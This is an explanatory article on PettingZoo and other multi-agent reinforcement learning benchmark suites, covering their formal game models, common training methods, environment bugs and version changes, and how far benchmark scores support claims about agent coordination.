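# PettingZoo and other multi-agent benchmark suites: what they test and how far their results generalise

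## What is a multi-agent environment, and what is a benchmark suite for?

PettingZoo is a Python library that gives many multi-agent environments one programming interface. An environment is a program that simulates a world. It takes the actions of one or more agents, works out what happens, and returns observations and rewards. Researchers use environments to study multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared world. Besides PettingZoo, they use the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), Overcooked, Hanabi, Level-Based Foraging and Melting Pot, among others. A typical paper reports that a new method earns more reward than older methods on some of these tasks, and concludes that the new method is better at getting agents to cooperate. Whether that conclusion holds depends largely on what the tasks require of the agents.

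### From one learner to several

Reinforcement learning with a single agent runs in a loop. At each time step the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a numerical reward. The rule the agent uses to pick actions, usually a neural network, is its policy. One run of the loop is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Later rewards are often discounted by multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. The agent is not told which action was right, so it learns by trying actions, observing the rewards that follow, and adjusting its policy to increase the return.

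The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) uses Level-Based Foraging, a small grid world, to explain how reinforcement learning extends from one agent to several. The agents are robots, and each robot and item has a level. Robots standing next to an item can collect it together if their levels add up to at least the item's level. Each robot can move in four directions, try to collect an item, or do nothing. At each step, the environment combines the robots' choices into one joint action, updates the grid, and sends each robot its own observation and reward.

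A single controller for three robots with six actions each must choose from 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 joint actions, and each additional robot multiplies that number by six. The textbook compares this approach with letting each robot learn separately, using an 11-by-11 grid with two robots, one item that either can collect alone and one that needs both. Averaged over 50 training runs, the robots that learned separately improved faster than the central controller, which had 36 joint actions to explore in each state. Both approaches ended with the same best plan, which takes 13 steps.

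Learning separately has a price, which is that the world no longer holds still. Write T(s′ | s, a) for the probability that joint action *a* takes the environment from state *s* to state *s′*, and πⱼ for the policy of agent *j*. From the point of view of agent *i*, which controls only its own action, the world moves with probability

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · Π πⱼ(aⱼ | s),

where the sum runs over everything the other agents might do (a₋ᵢ) and the product over the other agents' policies. The rules of the game, T, stay fixed. The policies πⱼ change all the time, because the other agents are learning too. The technical name for this is non-stationarity.

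The two-player game Stag Hunt makes the effect easy to compute. Two hunters who both go for the stag get 4 each. A hunter who goes for a hare gets 3 if the other chose the stag and 2 if the other also chose a hare, while a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If the partner picks the stag with probability *p*, hunting the stag yields 4*p* on average and hunting a hare yields 2 + *p*, so the stag is better only when *p* is above two thirds. Early in training, both hunters choose roughly at random, so hunting a hare yields more on average (2.5 against 2) and both learn to do it more often. As each hunter chooses the stag less often, the advantage of hunting a hare grows for the other. They can end up with 2 each, although they would get 4 each if they both hunted the stag.

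A second difficulty is coordination, which can fail even after every agent has stopped learning. Suppose two agents earn 10 when they choose the same one of two buttons, and nothing otherwise. The buttons are equally good, so an agent that knows only the value of its own actions has no reason to prefer one. Agents that train together usually settle on an arbitrary convention, which a new partner will not know.

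### Rewards, observations and the formal models

In a cooperative task, all agents receive the same reward. For example, every robot gets +1 whenever any robot collects an item. In a competitive task, one side's gain is the other's loss, as in chess, where the winner gets +1 and the loser gets −1. In a mixed task, the agents' interests overlap only in part. Level-Based Foraging, as its developers released it, is mixed. Only the robots that took part in collecting an item earn a reward for it, each in proportion to its level, so a robot has reason both to race the others to the light items and to help them with the heavy ones.

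The same environment can be used for more than one kind of task. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) gave all agents identical rewards in every task they studied, including foraging. They also made two competitive games cooperative, one of them a predator-prey chase, by having an already trained policy control the opponent.

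The formal models differ in who sees what and who is paid for what. A stochastic game consists of a set of agents, a set of states with probabilities for the starting state, a set of actions and a reward function for each agent, and the transition function T. Every agent sees the whole state. In a partially observable stochastic game (POSG) each agent gets only its own, possibly incomplete or noisy, observation, and still has its own reward function. A POSG in which all agents share one reward function is a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, and this is the standard model of a cooperative task. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by nine elements, ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩:

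| Element | Meaning | Example: cooperative foraging |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents | the robots |
| S | the states, with probabilities for the starting state | where robots and items are, and which items remain |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent *i* | four moves, collect, do nothing |
| T | the probability of each next state, given the state and the joint action | how moves and collections change the grid |
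| R | the one reward for the whole team | +1 when any robot collects an item |
| Oᵢ | the observations agent *i* can receive | the cells near robot *i* |
| O | the probability of each set of observations, given the joint action and the new state | which cells each robot sees after the move |
| H | the horizon, or number of steps | 50 |
| γ | the discount factor | 0.99 |

A solution is a set of policies, one for each agent, and each policy may use only what that agent has seen and done so far. The history matters because the latest observation can leave out something important, such as the location of an item that a robot passed three steps ago. Amato notes that reactive policies, which use only the latest observation, can be arbitrarily worse than policies with memory, but do well where the problem is not really partially observable.

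Counting the possible policies shows why the general problem is so hard. Take two agents with two actions and two possible observations each. Over three steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories, which gives it 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies and the pair 16,384. With a fourth step, the pair has more than a billion. In the worst case, finding the best joint policy takes time that grows roughly doubly exponentially, whereas a single agent that sees the full state can find its best policy in polynomial time. But this result describes the whole class of problems, and Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* that it does not make any particular benchmark hard in practice. A task can have the form of a Dec-POMDP and still be easy for agents with no memory.

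PettingZoo has to support competitive and mixed games as well as cooperative ones, so the Dec-POMDP is too narrow for it. In *PettingZoo*, Terry, Black and colleagues (2020) built the library on their own model, the Agent Environment Cycle (AEC) game, in which agents and the environment act one at a time, and proved that this model is equivalent to the POSG.

### How the agents train

Most work on cooperative tasks uses centralised training with decentralised execution. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019), which introduced SMAC, justifies this on the grounds that training usually takes place in a simulator, where the learning algorithm can have access to the full state and every agent's history, while each finished policy can use only its own agent's history. The scheme sits between two simpler ones. Under fully centralised control, agents pool their information even when they act,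 which is unrealistic for, say, cars that cannot exchange all their camera images in real time. Under fully decentralised learning, each agent has only its own experience. Amato says that nobody has formally defined the middle scheme, and counts as centralised training anything that uses information the agents will lack when they act.

Six methods recur in comparisons. Two of them are independent learners, which apply a single-agent method to each agent and treat the others as part of the environment:

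- **IQL** (independent Q-learning): each agent estimates the return it can expect from each of its actions, the Q-values, and takes the action with the highest estimate.
- **IPPO** (independent proximal policy optimisation): each agent adjusts its policy directly. A second network, the critic, estimates the return to come, and a limit on how far one update can move the policy keeps the changes small.

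Two use a centralised critic, which has access to the full state during training and is no longer needed afterwards:

- **MAA2C** (multi-agent advantage actor-critic): each agent has its own policy, and the central critic's estimates guide the updates, one for each batch of experience.
- **MAPPO** (multi-agent proximal policy optimisation): the same arrangement with IPPO's limit on each update, which allows several updates from one batch.

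The remaining two are value decomposition methods, which learn a Q-value for the team's joint action and split it into a part for each agent:

- **VDN** (value decomposition networks): the team's value is the sum of the agents' values.
- **QMIX**: a mixing network combines the agents' values in a more flexible way, on condition that the team's value never falls when one agent's value rises. Each agent can then pick its own best action, and the picks together are the best joint action according to the estimate.

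The condition in QMIX fails when one agent's best action depends on what another does at the same instant, as in the game with the two buttons. According to Amato, centralised critics are in theory equivalent to independent ones under mild assumptions, and in experiments they are often no better and sometimes worse. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment which method performs best on a given task.

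Parameter sharing affects how the results of such experiments should be read. With parameter sharing, all agents use one neural network, sometimes with a label added to each agent's input to identify the agent. The network learns from every agent's experience, and its size does not increase with the number of agents. In a 6-by-6 foraging task where two identical robots had to collect one item together, Albrecht and colleagues found that sharing sped up learning but left the final result about the same. Where two agents must go to two different places, identical policies cannot be best. In principle, the label lets one network produce different behaviour for different agents, though in practice it may not be enough. Sharing also blurs the categories above, since "independent" learners that share a network during training are not, strictly speaking, independent.

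The seed is the number that determines the random choices in a training run. Two runs of the same method on the same task can give very different results with different seeds, because they start from different random networks and try different actions. Researchers therefore train with several seeds and report the average and the spread. Papoudakis and colleagues used five seeds.

### Environments, tasks and suites

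An environment is the program, and a task is one fixed configuration of it, such as a particular map, layout or scenario. For example, Level-Based Foraging is an environment, and "15x15-3p-5f", a 15-by-15 grid with three players and five food items, is one of its tasks. A suite is a collection of environments or tasks published together for comparing methods. It can stay within one environment, like the set of StarCraft battles in SMAC, or span many unrelated games. A paper that reports results on "ten tasks" may therefore have used ten different environments or ten configurations of one.

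One purpose of a benchmark suite is to save researchers work. Terry and colleagues counted 9,480 new papers on multi-agent reinforcement learning in 2020, but the field had no standard way for agents and environments to exchange data, so moving a learning program from one environment to another took substantial effort. Single-agent research had such a standard, a library called Gym, and 669 installable packages depended on it. Terry and colleagues knew of only five multi-agent learning libraries with large user bases. They thought the lack of a standard also kept researchers from making more thorough comparisons.

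A suite also lets research groups compare their methods, which they could not do if each group tested on its own game. To provide reference figures, Papoudakis and colleagues ran nine methods, including the six above, on 25 tasks from two simple matrix games and four larger environments. The runs took almost 139,000 hours of processor time, not counting the search for good settings. The team searched for settings on one task per environment and used the best ones on that environment's other tasks. These choices affect the comparison, because even a good method looks weak with badly chosen settings.

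Environments also differ in the skills they require, and Albrecht and colleagues advise choosing them with this in mind. Agents must decide when and with whom to cooperate in foraging, what to tell a partner in some particle-world tasks, and how to position themselves and divide the work in StarCraft battles. A method may do well on one of these and badly on another.

### From a score to a claim

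A paper might conclude that method A coordinates better than method B because A earns a higher average return on a set of tasks. For that conclusion to hold, the difference in scores must first be real. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a method can look strong because of a specific map, number of agents, reward design, implementation detail or seed. For example, *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) reports that QMIX's advantage over VDN disappeared when other researchers re-analysed results on six of SMAC's 14 maps.

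Even a solid difference in scores shows only that A scores higher on these tasks. To conclude that A coordinates better, we also need the score to measure coordination and the tasks to represent the wider class of situations that the claim is about. Psychologists who design tests have long had names for these requirements. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, uses "construct validity" for whether a test measures what it is meant to measure, and "content validity" for whether its tasks cover all the important aspects of what it is meant to measure.

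Two robots can earn the full return on the 11-by-11 foraging task without taking any notice of each other. Every episode begins with the robots and items in the same places, so the robots could replay 13 memorised moves. A full return therefore does not show whether robots watch their partner and adapt. Tessera and colleagues point out more generally that high returns can hide a failure to learn the coordination the designers intended.

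Even if the robots do watch each other, the second step can still fail, because the task has only 42,602 possible states, whereas a 15-by-15 version with random positions and levels has about five billion. Good teamwork in the small task is weak evidence of good teamwork in the large one, and even weaker evidence of good teamwork in a kitchen or on a football pitch. Success against one opponent also may not carry over to another. *MARL-BattleGrounds* cites an agent in Google Research Football, a simulated football game, that learned to beat a frozen earlier agent and then played poorly against the game's built-in bot.

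Adding tasks helps with the second failure, because a wider sample represents the class better, but it does not help with the first if memorised moves also succeed on the new tasks.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), which examined 56 AI benchmarks of various kinds, notes that few if any have been formally checked for construct validity, meaning whether they measure the concept they are meant to measure. It also found that some benchmarks with a similar format agreed with each other more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025) argues that popular software has steered cooperative research towards a few environments, chiefly SMAC and Google Research Football. In its tests on a broader range of cooperative tasks, some supposedly state-of-the-art methods did worse than standard baselines.

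These problems matter more when the claim is broader. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of benchmark criticism, reports that they are worst when a benchmark is presented as measuring a general capability. A team that wants to win on six particular StarCraft maps can judge its success directly from the scores. To claim that one method trains StarCraft units better than another, the team also has to show that the six maps are representative of StarCraft battles. To claim that the method makes agents better at coordinating, it must also show that performance in those battles reflects coordination. The return alone doesn't establish either assumption.

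## How does PettingZoo represent a multi-agent game?

PettingZoo represents every game as a sequence of turns. One agent at a time receives an observation and acts, even in games whose rules have all agents move at once. Terry and colleagues chose this design because neither of the two formal models that most earlier software followed could provide one interface for all kinds of games.

### Two models that each fit some games

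Most earlier software followed the POSG model, in which all agents act, observe and collect rewards together. In RLlib, a library of learning algorithms, a program gives the environment a dictionary with one action for each agent and gets back dictionaries of observations and rewards. This is a small extension of Gym, the single-agent standard. It works well for foraging robots but badly for chess, where only one player may move at a time and the program has to keep supplying a dummy action for the player who is waiting. Games in which agents die or appear halfway through are also awkward, because the learning program has to handle lists that change length.

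Researchers usually represent turn-based games in extensive form, a model from game theory that lays out a game as a tree. Each path from the root to a leaf is one complete sequence of moves, and an extra player, Nature, makes the random ones, such as dealing cards. OpenSpiel, DeepMind's library of board and card games, follows this model. Terry and colleagues thought the model too complicated for beginners. Its formal definition also gives rewards only at the end of the game, whereas agents that learn by trial and error often need them along the way. OpenSpiel's interface also could not handle continuous actions, such as how hard a walking robot should push with its leg, which ruled out a class of robot-control tasks. OpenSpiel's developers chose this limit, and the model does not require it.

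Some developers of two-player games kept Gym's single-agent interface and switched which player the program controlled at each step. This works for two players who alternate, but not for Uno, in which a card can reverse the order of play, or for games in which players drop out.

### What an AEC game is

Terry and colleagues' AEC game numbers the agents from 1 to N and gives the environment turns of its own, as agent 0. Backgammon is a convenient example because it has both players and dice:

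| Element | Meaning | Example: backgammon |
|---|---|---|
| S, s₀ | the states and the starting state | positions of the pieces, the dice, and whose turn it is |
| N | the number of agents, not counting the environment | 2 |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent *i*; the environment has only an empty action | legal moves |
| Tᵢ | the state that follows when agent *i* takes an action | the board after the move |
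| P | the probability of each next state when the environment has its turn | the dice roll |
| Rᵢ | the probability of each reward for agent *i*, whoever has just acted | +1 or −1 when a player clears the board |
| Ωᵢ, Oᵢ | the observations agent *i* can receive, and their probabilities in each state | the board and the dice |
| ν | the next-agent function: the probability that each agent acts next | the environment after a player's move, then the other player |

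The environment takes the first turn, so it can decide at random who starts. After that, whoever has the turn receives an observation and picks an action, and the state changes. The same agent action from the same state always has the same result, and all randomness in the state changes comes from the environment's turns. If an agent's action should have a random result, the next-agent function passes the turn to the environment, which draws the result.

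The next-agent function allows unusual turn orders. ν(s, i, a, j) is the probability that agent *j* acts next, given that agent *i* has just taken action *a* in state *s*. In a four-player game of Uno, if player 1 plays a card that skips the next player, player 3 has probability 1 and everyone else has 0. An agent that has left the game has probability 0 from then on.

The reward function records whose turn produced each reward. Rᵢ(s, j, a, s′, r) is the probability that agent *i* receives reward *r* when agent *j* takes action *a* and the state changes from *s* to *s′*. An agent can therefore receive a reward on another agent's turn. In backgammon, for example, the loser receives −1 on the winner's last move. In a POSG, each agent instead receives one number per step, which combines the effects of its own action, the other agents' actions and chance. Separating these effects requires changing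 the model, for example to return a table of rewards instead of a list.

### One round of rock-paper-scissors

A program that uses the AEC interface repeats three calls. `agent_iter` yields the agent whose turn it is. `last` returns that agent's observation and reward, a termination flag, a truncation flag, and a dictionary of extra information. `step` carries out the agent's action and passes the turn on. Termination means that the game ended for that agent under the game's rules, and truncation means that it ran out of time. Until September 2022 the library had a single "done" flag for both, according to the *Release Notes* (2026) of the Farama Foundation, which maintains PettingZoo.

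An odd feature of turn-taking is that an agent cannot know the full result of its action until the others have moved. The reward from `last` is therefore the total that the agent has received since it last acted, as the Farama Foundation's *Basic Usage* guide explains. Suppose that A and B play a single round, and A chooses rock and B paper:

| Turn | Agent | What `last` returns | Action given to `step` | What the environment does |
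|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | reward 0, game on | rock | stores the choice |
| 2 | B | reward 0, game on | paper | compares the choices, gives A −1 and B +1, and ends the game |
| 3 | A | reward −1, game over | none | removes A |
| 4 | B | reward +1, game over | none | removes B, and the loop ends |

The environment has to keep A's choice out of B's observation on turn 2. Otherwise B could win every time.

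Without turns 3 and 4, the learning program would never receive the final rewards. If the environment dropped A as soon as the game ended, `agent_iter` would not select A again, and A could not learn that rock had lost. The Farama Foundation's *AEC API* documentation treats this extra turn as effectively compulsory and warns that an environment without it can leave the loop running forever.

The formal model gives the environment its own turn, which the table omits. Most PettingZoo environments combine the environment's update with the action just before it, here B's choice on turn 2. A developer who wants to keep them separate can add an agent named `env`, whose action is always empty. Terry and colleagues expected few people to need this.

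The interface also lets a program read information that an agent would not normally have: each agent's reward from the most recent action, any agent's observation at any time, and, in many environments, the full state, which centralised critics need during training. In games with illegal moves, such as chess, the environment can supply a mask that marks the legal ones.

### The Parallel API

PettingZoo has a second interface, which follows the POSG, for games in which everyone moves at once. According to the Farama Foundation's *Parallel API* documentation, `reset` returns every agent's first observation, and `step` takes a dictionary of actions and returns dictionaries of observations, rewards, terminations, truncations and extra information. The round of rock-paper-scissors above takes one call to `step`. Terry and colleagues added this interface because simulations with very many agents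 run faster with fewer Python function calls.

PettingZoo can convert environments between its AEC and parallel interfaces, but not always. An AEC environment can become a parallel one only if it updates the world once per cycle, after every agent has chosen an action. Rock-paper-scissors meets this condition, but chess does not, because Black has to see White's move before replying.

### Why the two models can describe the same games

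Terry and colleagues proved that a model in which agents take turns can also describe a game in which they move at the same time. Their construction works like a card game in which the players take turns putting a card face down, then reveal all the cards together.

In a POSG with N agents, P(s, a₁, …, a_N, s′) is the probability that the joint action takes state *s* to state *s′*. Any such game has an equivalent AEC game whose states have the form (s, a₁, …, a_N), which hold the old state plus one slot for each agent's action.

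1. Agents 1 to N take their turns in order. Agent *i* writes its action into slot *i*, and nothing else changes.
2. Each agent's observation depends only on *s*, not on the slots. An agent that moves late in the round therefore learns nothing about the earlier choices.
3. After agent N, the environment takes its turn. It draws the new state *s′* with the original probability P(s, a₁, …, a_N, s′) and pays every agent the reward it would have received in the POSG. The turn then returns to agent 1.

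One step of the POSG thus becomes N + 1 steps of the AEC game. Both games start in the same state. If each state has the same probability in both games after *t* rounds, the same is true after *t* + 1, because the environment's turn uses the same joint action and transition probabilities as the POSG. By induction, the state probabilities match in every round. The rewards also match, since they are zero on the agents' turns and equal to the original rewards on the environment's turn.

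The larger number of steps affects discounting. A 50-step foraging episode with three robots becomes 200 AEC steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 50 steps away keeps about 61% of its value. If a learning program applied the same factor at each of the 200 AEC steps, the reward would keep only about 13%, and the agents would be training on a different problem. To avoid this, the program has to discount once per round.

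The proof in the other direction builds a POSG from an AEC game by recording in the state which agent's turn it is. Every agent submits an action at every step, but only that agent's action has any effect. AEC games allow random rewards, while Terry and colleagues' version of the POSG does not, so the construction draws the rewards at random as part of the new state, and the reward function returns them.

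The two models can therefore describe the same games. The construction for turn-based games still has the problem described for chess, since the waiting player must take a dummy action. Any advantage AEC games have must be practical, in that people find it easier to write correct programs with them. Terry and colleagues support this claim with bugs they found in two popular environments.

### Pursuit: a reward that mixed skill with chance

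In Pursuit, eight agents chase 30 evaders around a grid. Each pursuer sees a 7-by-7 square around itself and can move one cell or stay put, while the evaders move at random. When pursuers surround an evader on all sides, with the edge of the grid counting as a side, each pursuer that contributed gets a reward of 5.

In the original code, the pursuers moved, then the evaders moved, and then the environment checked for captures. An evader that the pursuers had just caught could move away before the check, so the pursuers' reward depended partly on a random move made after their own. This was hard to notice through the POSG interface, which returned only one total reward. Under the AEC model, Terry and colleagues had to assign each reward to a turn, which split the total into a predictable part from the pursuers' moves and a random part from the evaders' moves. They removed the random part by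 swapping two lines of code.

They then trained agents on versions with and without the random part, using parameter sharing. With Ape-X DQN, a method that learns Q-values, they ran each version four times. Agents in the corrected version did better every time and earned 22.03% more total reward on average. With PPO, the single-agent method behind IPPO and MAPPO, the gain was 16.12%.

These figures do not show how much of the gain came from better learning. If the team scored each version by its own reward rule, some of the gain would come from counting captures that the old rule missed. Terry and colleagues also say that having the evaders move second was not itself a mistake, since it is a way of making the chase harder. The experiment does show how sensitive a score can be to the environment's code, since swapping two lines raised it by about a fifth with the method unchanged.

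### Cleanup: an outcome that depended on agents' numbers

Cleanup is a game about shared resources. Agents earn rewards by collecting apples, but apples grow only if someone cleans the river, which earns nothing directly. An agent cleans by firing three parallel beams, each up to five tiles long. Each beam passes over clean tiles, then stops at the first dirty tile it reaches and cleans it.

Terry and colleagues examined a widely used open-source version of the game. When two agents tried to enter the same tile, its code picked one at random, but it always fired the agents' beams in the order of their numbers. Suppose a dirty tile is close to two agents, and behind it is another that only one of them can reach. If the agent that can't reach the far tile fires first, it cleans the near one, and its partner's beam then passes over the clean tile and cleans the far one. If the agents' numbers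 are swapped, the partner fires first, its beam stops at the near tile, and the far one stays dirty. The same positions and actions therefore give different results depending on how the agents are numbered.

This is a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the order in which the program carries out operations that should be simultaneous. The agent that fired second was also acting on an outdated observation, because the river had changed since it looked. The bug went unnoticed for years, and Terry and colleagues did not measure whether it affected any published result.

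With an AEC interface, the second agent would observe the river after the first had fired and could choose a different action. Such interfaces rule out this class of bug only if the environment updates after every turn, although Terry and colleagues say they rule it out entirely. If the environment stores the actions and carries them out at the end of a round, as in the equivalence proof, its developer still has to choose which beam fires first and can introduce the same bias. An environment that supports both of PettingZoo's interfaces has to work this way.

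PettingZoo's own games have also had misdirected rewards. In December 2022 its developers fixed Waterworld, a game in which agents hunt for food together, because the code had picked the wrong agent when adding rewards. They had already corrected a major error in Pursuit's observations in January 2021, and in December of that year they partly redesigned the game and noted that it was "now learnable". Two case studies show that turn-by-turn accounting can expose bugs that a combined reward hides, but not that developers who use AEC games make fewer mistakes overall.

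### What changed when older environments moved in

At the time of Terry and colleagues' paper, PettingZoo had 63 environments in six families. Three of the families, the Multi-Agent Particle Environments (MPE), MAgent and SISL, came from earlier research projects. Their code was popular, but nobody maintained it, and getting it to run took a lot of work. During that work, Terry and colleagues also changed some of the tasks.

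In MPE, agents move around a plane and, in some tasks, send each other messages. The original agents had continuous actions. PettingZoo's version replaced these with a discrete set that has one action for each combination of movement and message, so an agent with five movements and ten messages chooses from 50 actions. The Farama Foundation's *MPE* page also lists changes to make the rewards consistent and tidy up some observations. Continuous actions returned as an option in July 2021, but they did not push agents in the same direction as the discrete ones until a fix in January 2024. In May 2023 the developers also changed the order in which the simulation updates positions and velocities, to match the original paper, so earlier results came from slightly different physics.

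MAgent's games are battles and hunts between large groups of agents. In the original battle games, each agent could see a minimap, which the Farama Foundation's *Key Concepts* guide describes as two density maps of where the teams are, along with the agent's own position. PettingZoo turned the minimap off by default, so that agents would have to communicate implicitly to produce complex group behaviour. Agents in the new version therefore have less information, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that they learned less. Terry and colleagues also changed the rewards in two other games, Gather and Tiger-Deer, so that the agents' group behaviour would not follow directly from their rewards.

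The Farama Foundation discourages direct comparison with the results in the original paper because SISL, the family that includes Pursuit, has changed so much.

PettingZoo's own environments have also changed. Until June 2021, for instance, players in the Pong games could refuse to serve indefinitely without penalty. Every environment's name ends in a version number, as in `pistonball_v6`, which the developers raise by one whenever a change might affect learning results. Terry and colleagues used version 3 of Cooperative Pong and version 7 of Knights Archers Zombies when they published baseline scores for the games they had designed. By April 2026 Cooperative Pong was at version 6, and Knights Archers Zombies has since reached version 10. New scores on these games are therefore not directly comparable with the published baselines.

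Even the full name may not be enough to identify a task. MPE now has its own package, MPE2, and according to the Farama Foundation's *MPE (moved to MPE2)* page, the environments kept their names and versions. But according to MPE2's *Release Notes* (Farama Foundation, 2026), version 1.0.0, released in April 2026, added signals that can end an episode when agents capture a landmark, and version 1.1.1, released in September, changed the default of a setting that rescales the agents' world. The notes for these two releases don't mention new version numbers for the affected environments. A study that reports results on `simple_spread_v3`, in which agents spread out over landmarks, should therefore also state the package and release it used.

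MPE2's developers also added an option to report extra measurements, such as how many landmarks the agents captured, because, they say, rewards in these environments generally do not show how effective a policy is.

### The library in 2026

The most recent release in PettingZoo's notes is 1.26.1, from 27 April 2026, which only updated a dependency. Version 1.26.0, released the day before, added support for Python 3.13 and 3.14 and removed MPE and Waterworld. A later release may exist, because Farama's documentation now uses a `make` function to create environments, and that function appears in none of these notes. According to the Farama Foundation, Travis Virgil manages the project and Albert Han maintains it, with help from the wider Farama team.

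Four of the original six families remain in the package:

| Family | Contents at publication | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | multi-player Atari games | in the package |
| Butterfly | five cooperative games by PettingZoo's developers | in the package, without Prison and Prospector |
| Classic | board and card games | in the package, without Mahjong, Dou Dizhu, Backgammon and Checkers |
| SISL | Pursuit, Waterworld and Multiwalker | in the package, without Waterworld |
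| MPE | nine particle-world environments | moved to MPE2 |
| MAgent | battles and hunts with many agents | moved to MAgent2 |

Both of the families that moved out still use PettingZoo's interfaces. In most cases, switching only requires installing the new package and changing one line of code, as the Farama Foundation's *MAgent (moved to MAgent2)* page shows for MAgent. Other groups have written PettingZoo versions of SMAC, its successor SMACv2 and Google Research Football. Melting Pot works with PettingZoo through a conversion tool and includes the scenarios from Cleanup's social-dilemma collection, according to the Farama Foundation's *Third-Party Environments* list. PettingZoo has become a shared interface more than a fixed collection of games. If a paper says that it tested a method "on PettingZoo", readers can tell which interface it used but not which tasks the agents faced.

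Terry and colleagues expected the turn-by-turn design to cause serious slowdowns in games with far more than 10,000 agents, because the program has to step through the agents one at a time in Python. They accepted this limit, reasoning that simulations of that size need truly parallel code, which almost certainly means another programming language. They also hoped to later add environments that a program generates afresh, so that researchers could test how well agents generalise to situations not seen in training.

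## What do the tasks in PettingZoo and other suites ask of agents?

Prison, a PettingZoo game that Terry and colleagues wrote for finding bugs in learning programs, was meant to be the simplest possible multi-agent game. Each agent paces its own cell and earns 1 point for getting from one end to the other. Nothing it does affects the others, so a perfect score takes no cooperation. Hanabi, a card game in the same library with the same interface, does require cooperation, because players can't see their own cards and depend on hints from their partners.

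### How tasks differ

Tasks can reward the whole team or individual agents. With a shared reward, an agent can't easily tell whether its own action helped, which is known as the credit assignment problem. Individual rewards give a clearer signal but may let an agent gain by taking a point from a teammate. Some tasks give dense rewards at nearly every step, for example based on distance from a goal. Others give sparse rewards only after a long series of correct actions, which agents that begin by acting at random may never complete.

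Some tasks have two agents and others have several hundred. The agents may be interchangeable, or they may differ in speed, weapons or available actions. If they differ, a policy shared by all of them has to identify which kind of agent it is controlling.

Tasks also differ in what each agent sees. An agent may see the whole world, the area around it, or everything except one crucial fact. A limited view makes a task harder only if the hidden part would change what the agent should do. Some tasks let agents send messages, which are actions with no physical effect. Even without messages, agents can learn something from how their partners move.

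Randomness can enter through the starting position, later events, or both. Without it, agents can memorise their moves, as in the 11-by-11 foraging task. Whether actions are discrete or continuous affects the choice of method, because IQL, VDN and QMIX in their usual forms compare the values of all of an agent's actions and so need a finite list.

### PettingZoo's families

The Atari tasks are multi-player versions of old console games. All players see the same screen, and in most games two players compete against each other. Only one of the seven kinds of game that Terry and colleagues list is fully cooperative.

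Space Invaders gives players reasons both to cooperate and to compete. According to the Farama Foundation's *Space Invaders* page, two ships shoot at descending aliens worth 5 to 30 points each, and a player gets 200 points when the aliens hit the other ship. But the ships share three lives, so each hit also brings both players closer to the end of the game. One player's high score could therefore come from teamwork or sabotage.

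The Atari console has no randomness. The Farama Foundation's *Atari* page warns that agents could in theory memorise exact sequences of actions, and recommends an add-on that makes the game repeat an agent's previous action a quarter of the time. A single frame can also omit figures, because the console draws some of them only in every second or third frame. Researchers usually give agents several frames at once.

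Terry and colleagues designed the **Butterfly** family to add cooperative games to a library that was mostly competitive. In Pistonball, 20 pistons in a row move up and down to roll a ball to the left wall. Each piston sees only itself, its immediate neighbours and the space above them, so at any moment most pistons can't see the ball. By default the ball starts at a random place with a random spin.

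All pistons in *Pistonball* get the same reward. The Farama Foundation's page for the task gives the example of a ball that starts 300 pixels from the wall and moves 5 pixels left in one step, which earns the pistons 100 × 5/300, or about 1.7, minus a time penalty of 0.1. If the ball reaches the wall, the distance rewards add up to 100, so the return is 100 minus a tenth of the number of steps. A team that needs 40 steps gets 96 and a team that needs the full 125 gets 87.5, so taking about three times as long lowers the score by less than a tenth.

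Good play may not require the indirect communication between pistons that Terry and colleagues say it does. A piston could stay low until the ball has passed over it and then rise to push the ball on, without knowing what distant pistons are doing. Terry and colleagues' baseline learned an optimal policy with PPO and one network shared by all pistons, after a search for good hyperparameters.

In Cooperative Pong, two players each control a paddle and try to keep a ball in play. Both see the whole screen. The right paddle is shaped like a tiered wedding cake, so the ball bounces off it differently. The Farama Foundation's *Cooperative Pong* page gives the reward as about 0.11 per step for each player, up to 100 over 900 steps, with a penalty of 10 if the ball goes out. The ball starts in a random direction, but by default its bounces are not random. The players never have to act together at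 the same instant. Terry and colleagues intended the game to be very simple, and their baseline learned to play it optimally. They used one network for both paddles and inverted the colours in one player's picture to indicate which paddle the network was controlling.

In Knights Archers Zombies, two knights and two archers defend the bottom of the screen against zombies that approach on unpredictable paths. A knight swings a mace and can't do anything else until the swing is over. An archer shoots from a distance and can move while waiting for the next shot. Zombies kill agents by touching them, and the game ends when all agents are dead or a zombie reaches the bottom.

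In Knights Archers Zombies, each agent earns a point only for its own kills. An archer gains nothing when a knight kills the zombie it was aiming at, although the whole team loses if nobody kills it. Terry and colleagues say the game needs "extraordinarily high levels of agent coordination" and describe it as partially observable. In the current version, according to the Farama Foundation's *Knights Archers Zombies (‘KAZ’)* page, each agent by default receives a list of every agent, weapon and zombie with its position and heading. Researchers who want a limited view have to choose the picture-based observations, which show only the area around the agent. Two papers that test on the game can therefore differ in whether agents see the whole world. The baseline learned to play reasonably but did not reach the optimum.

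The **Classic** family consists of board and card games such as chess, Go and poker. Players take turns, nearly all the games are competitive, and in most the reward comes at the end. Chess players can see the whole state of the game, but poker players cannot see their opponent's cards.

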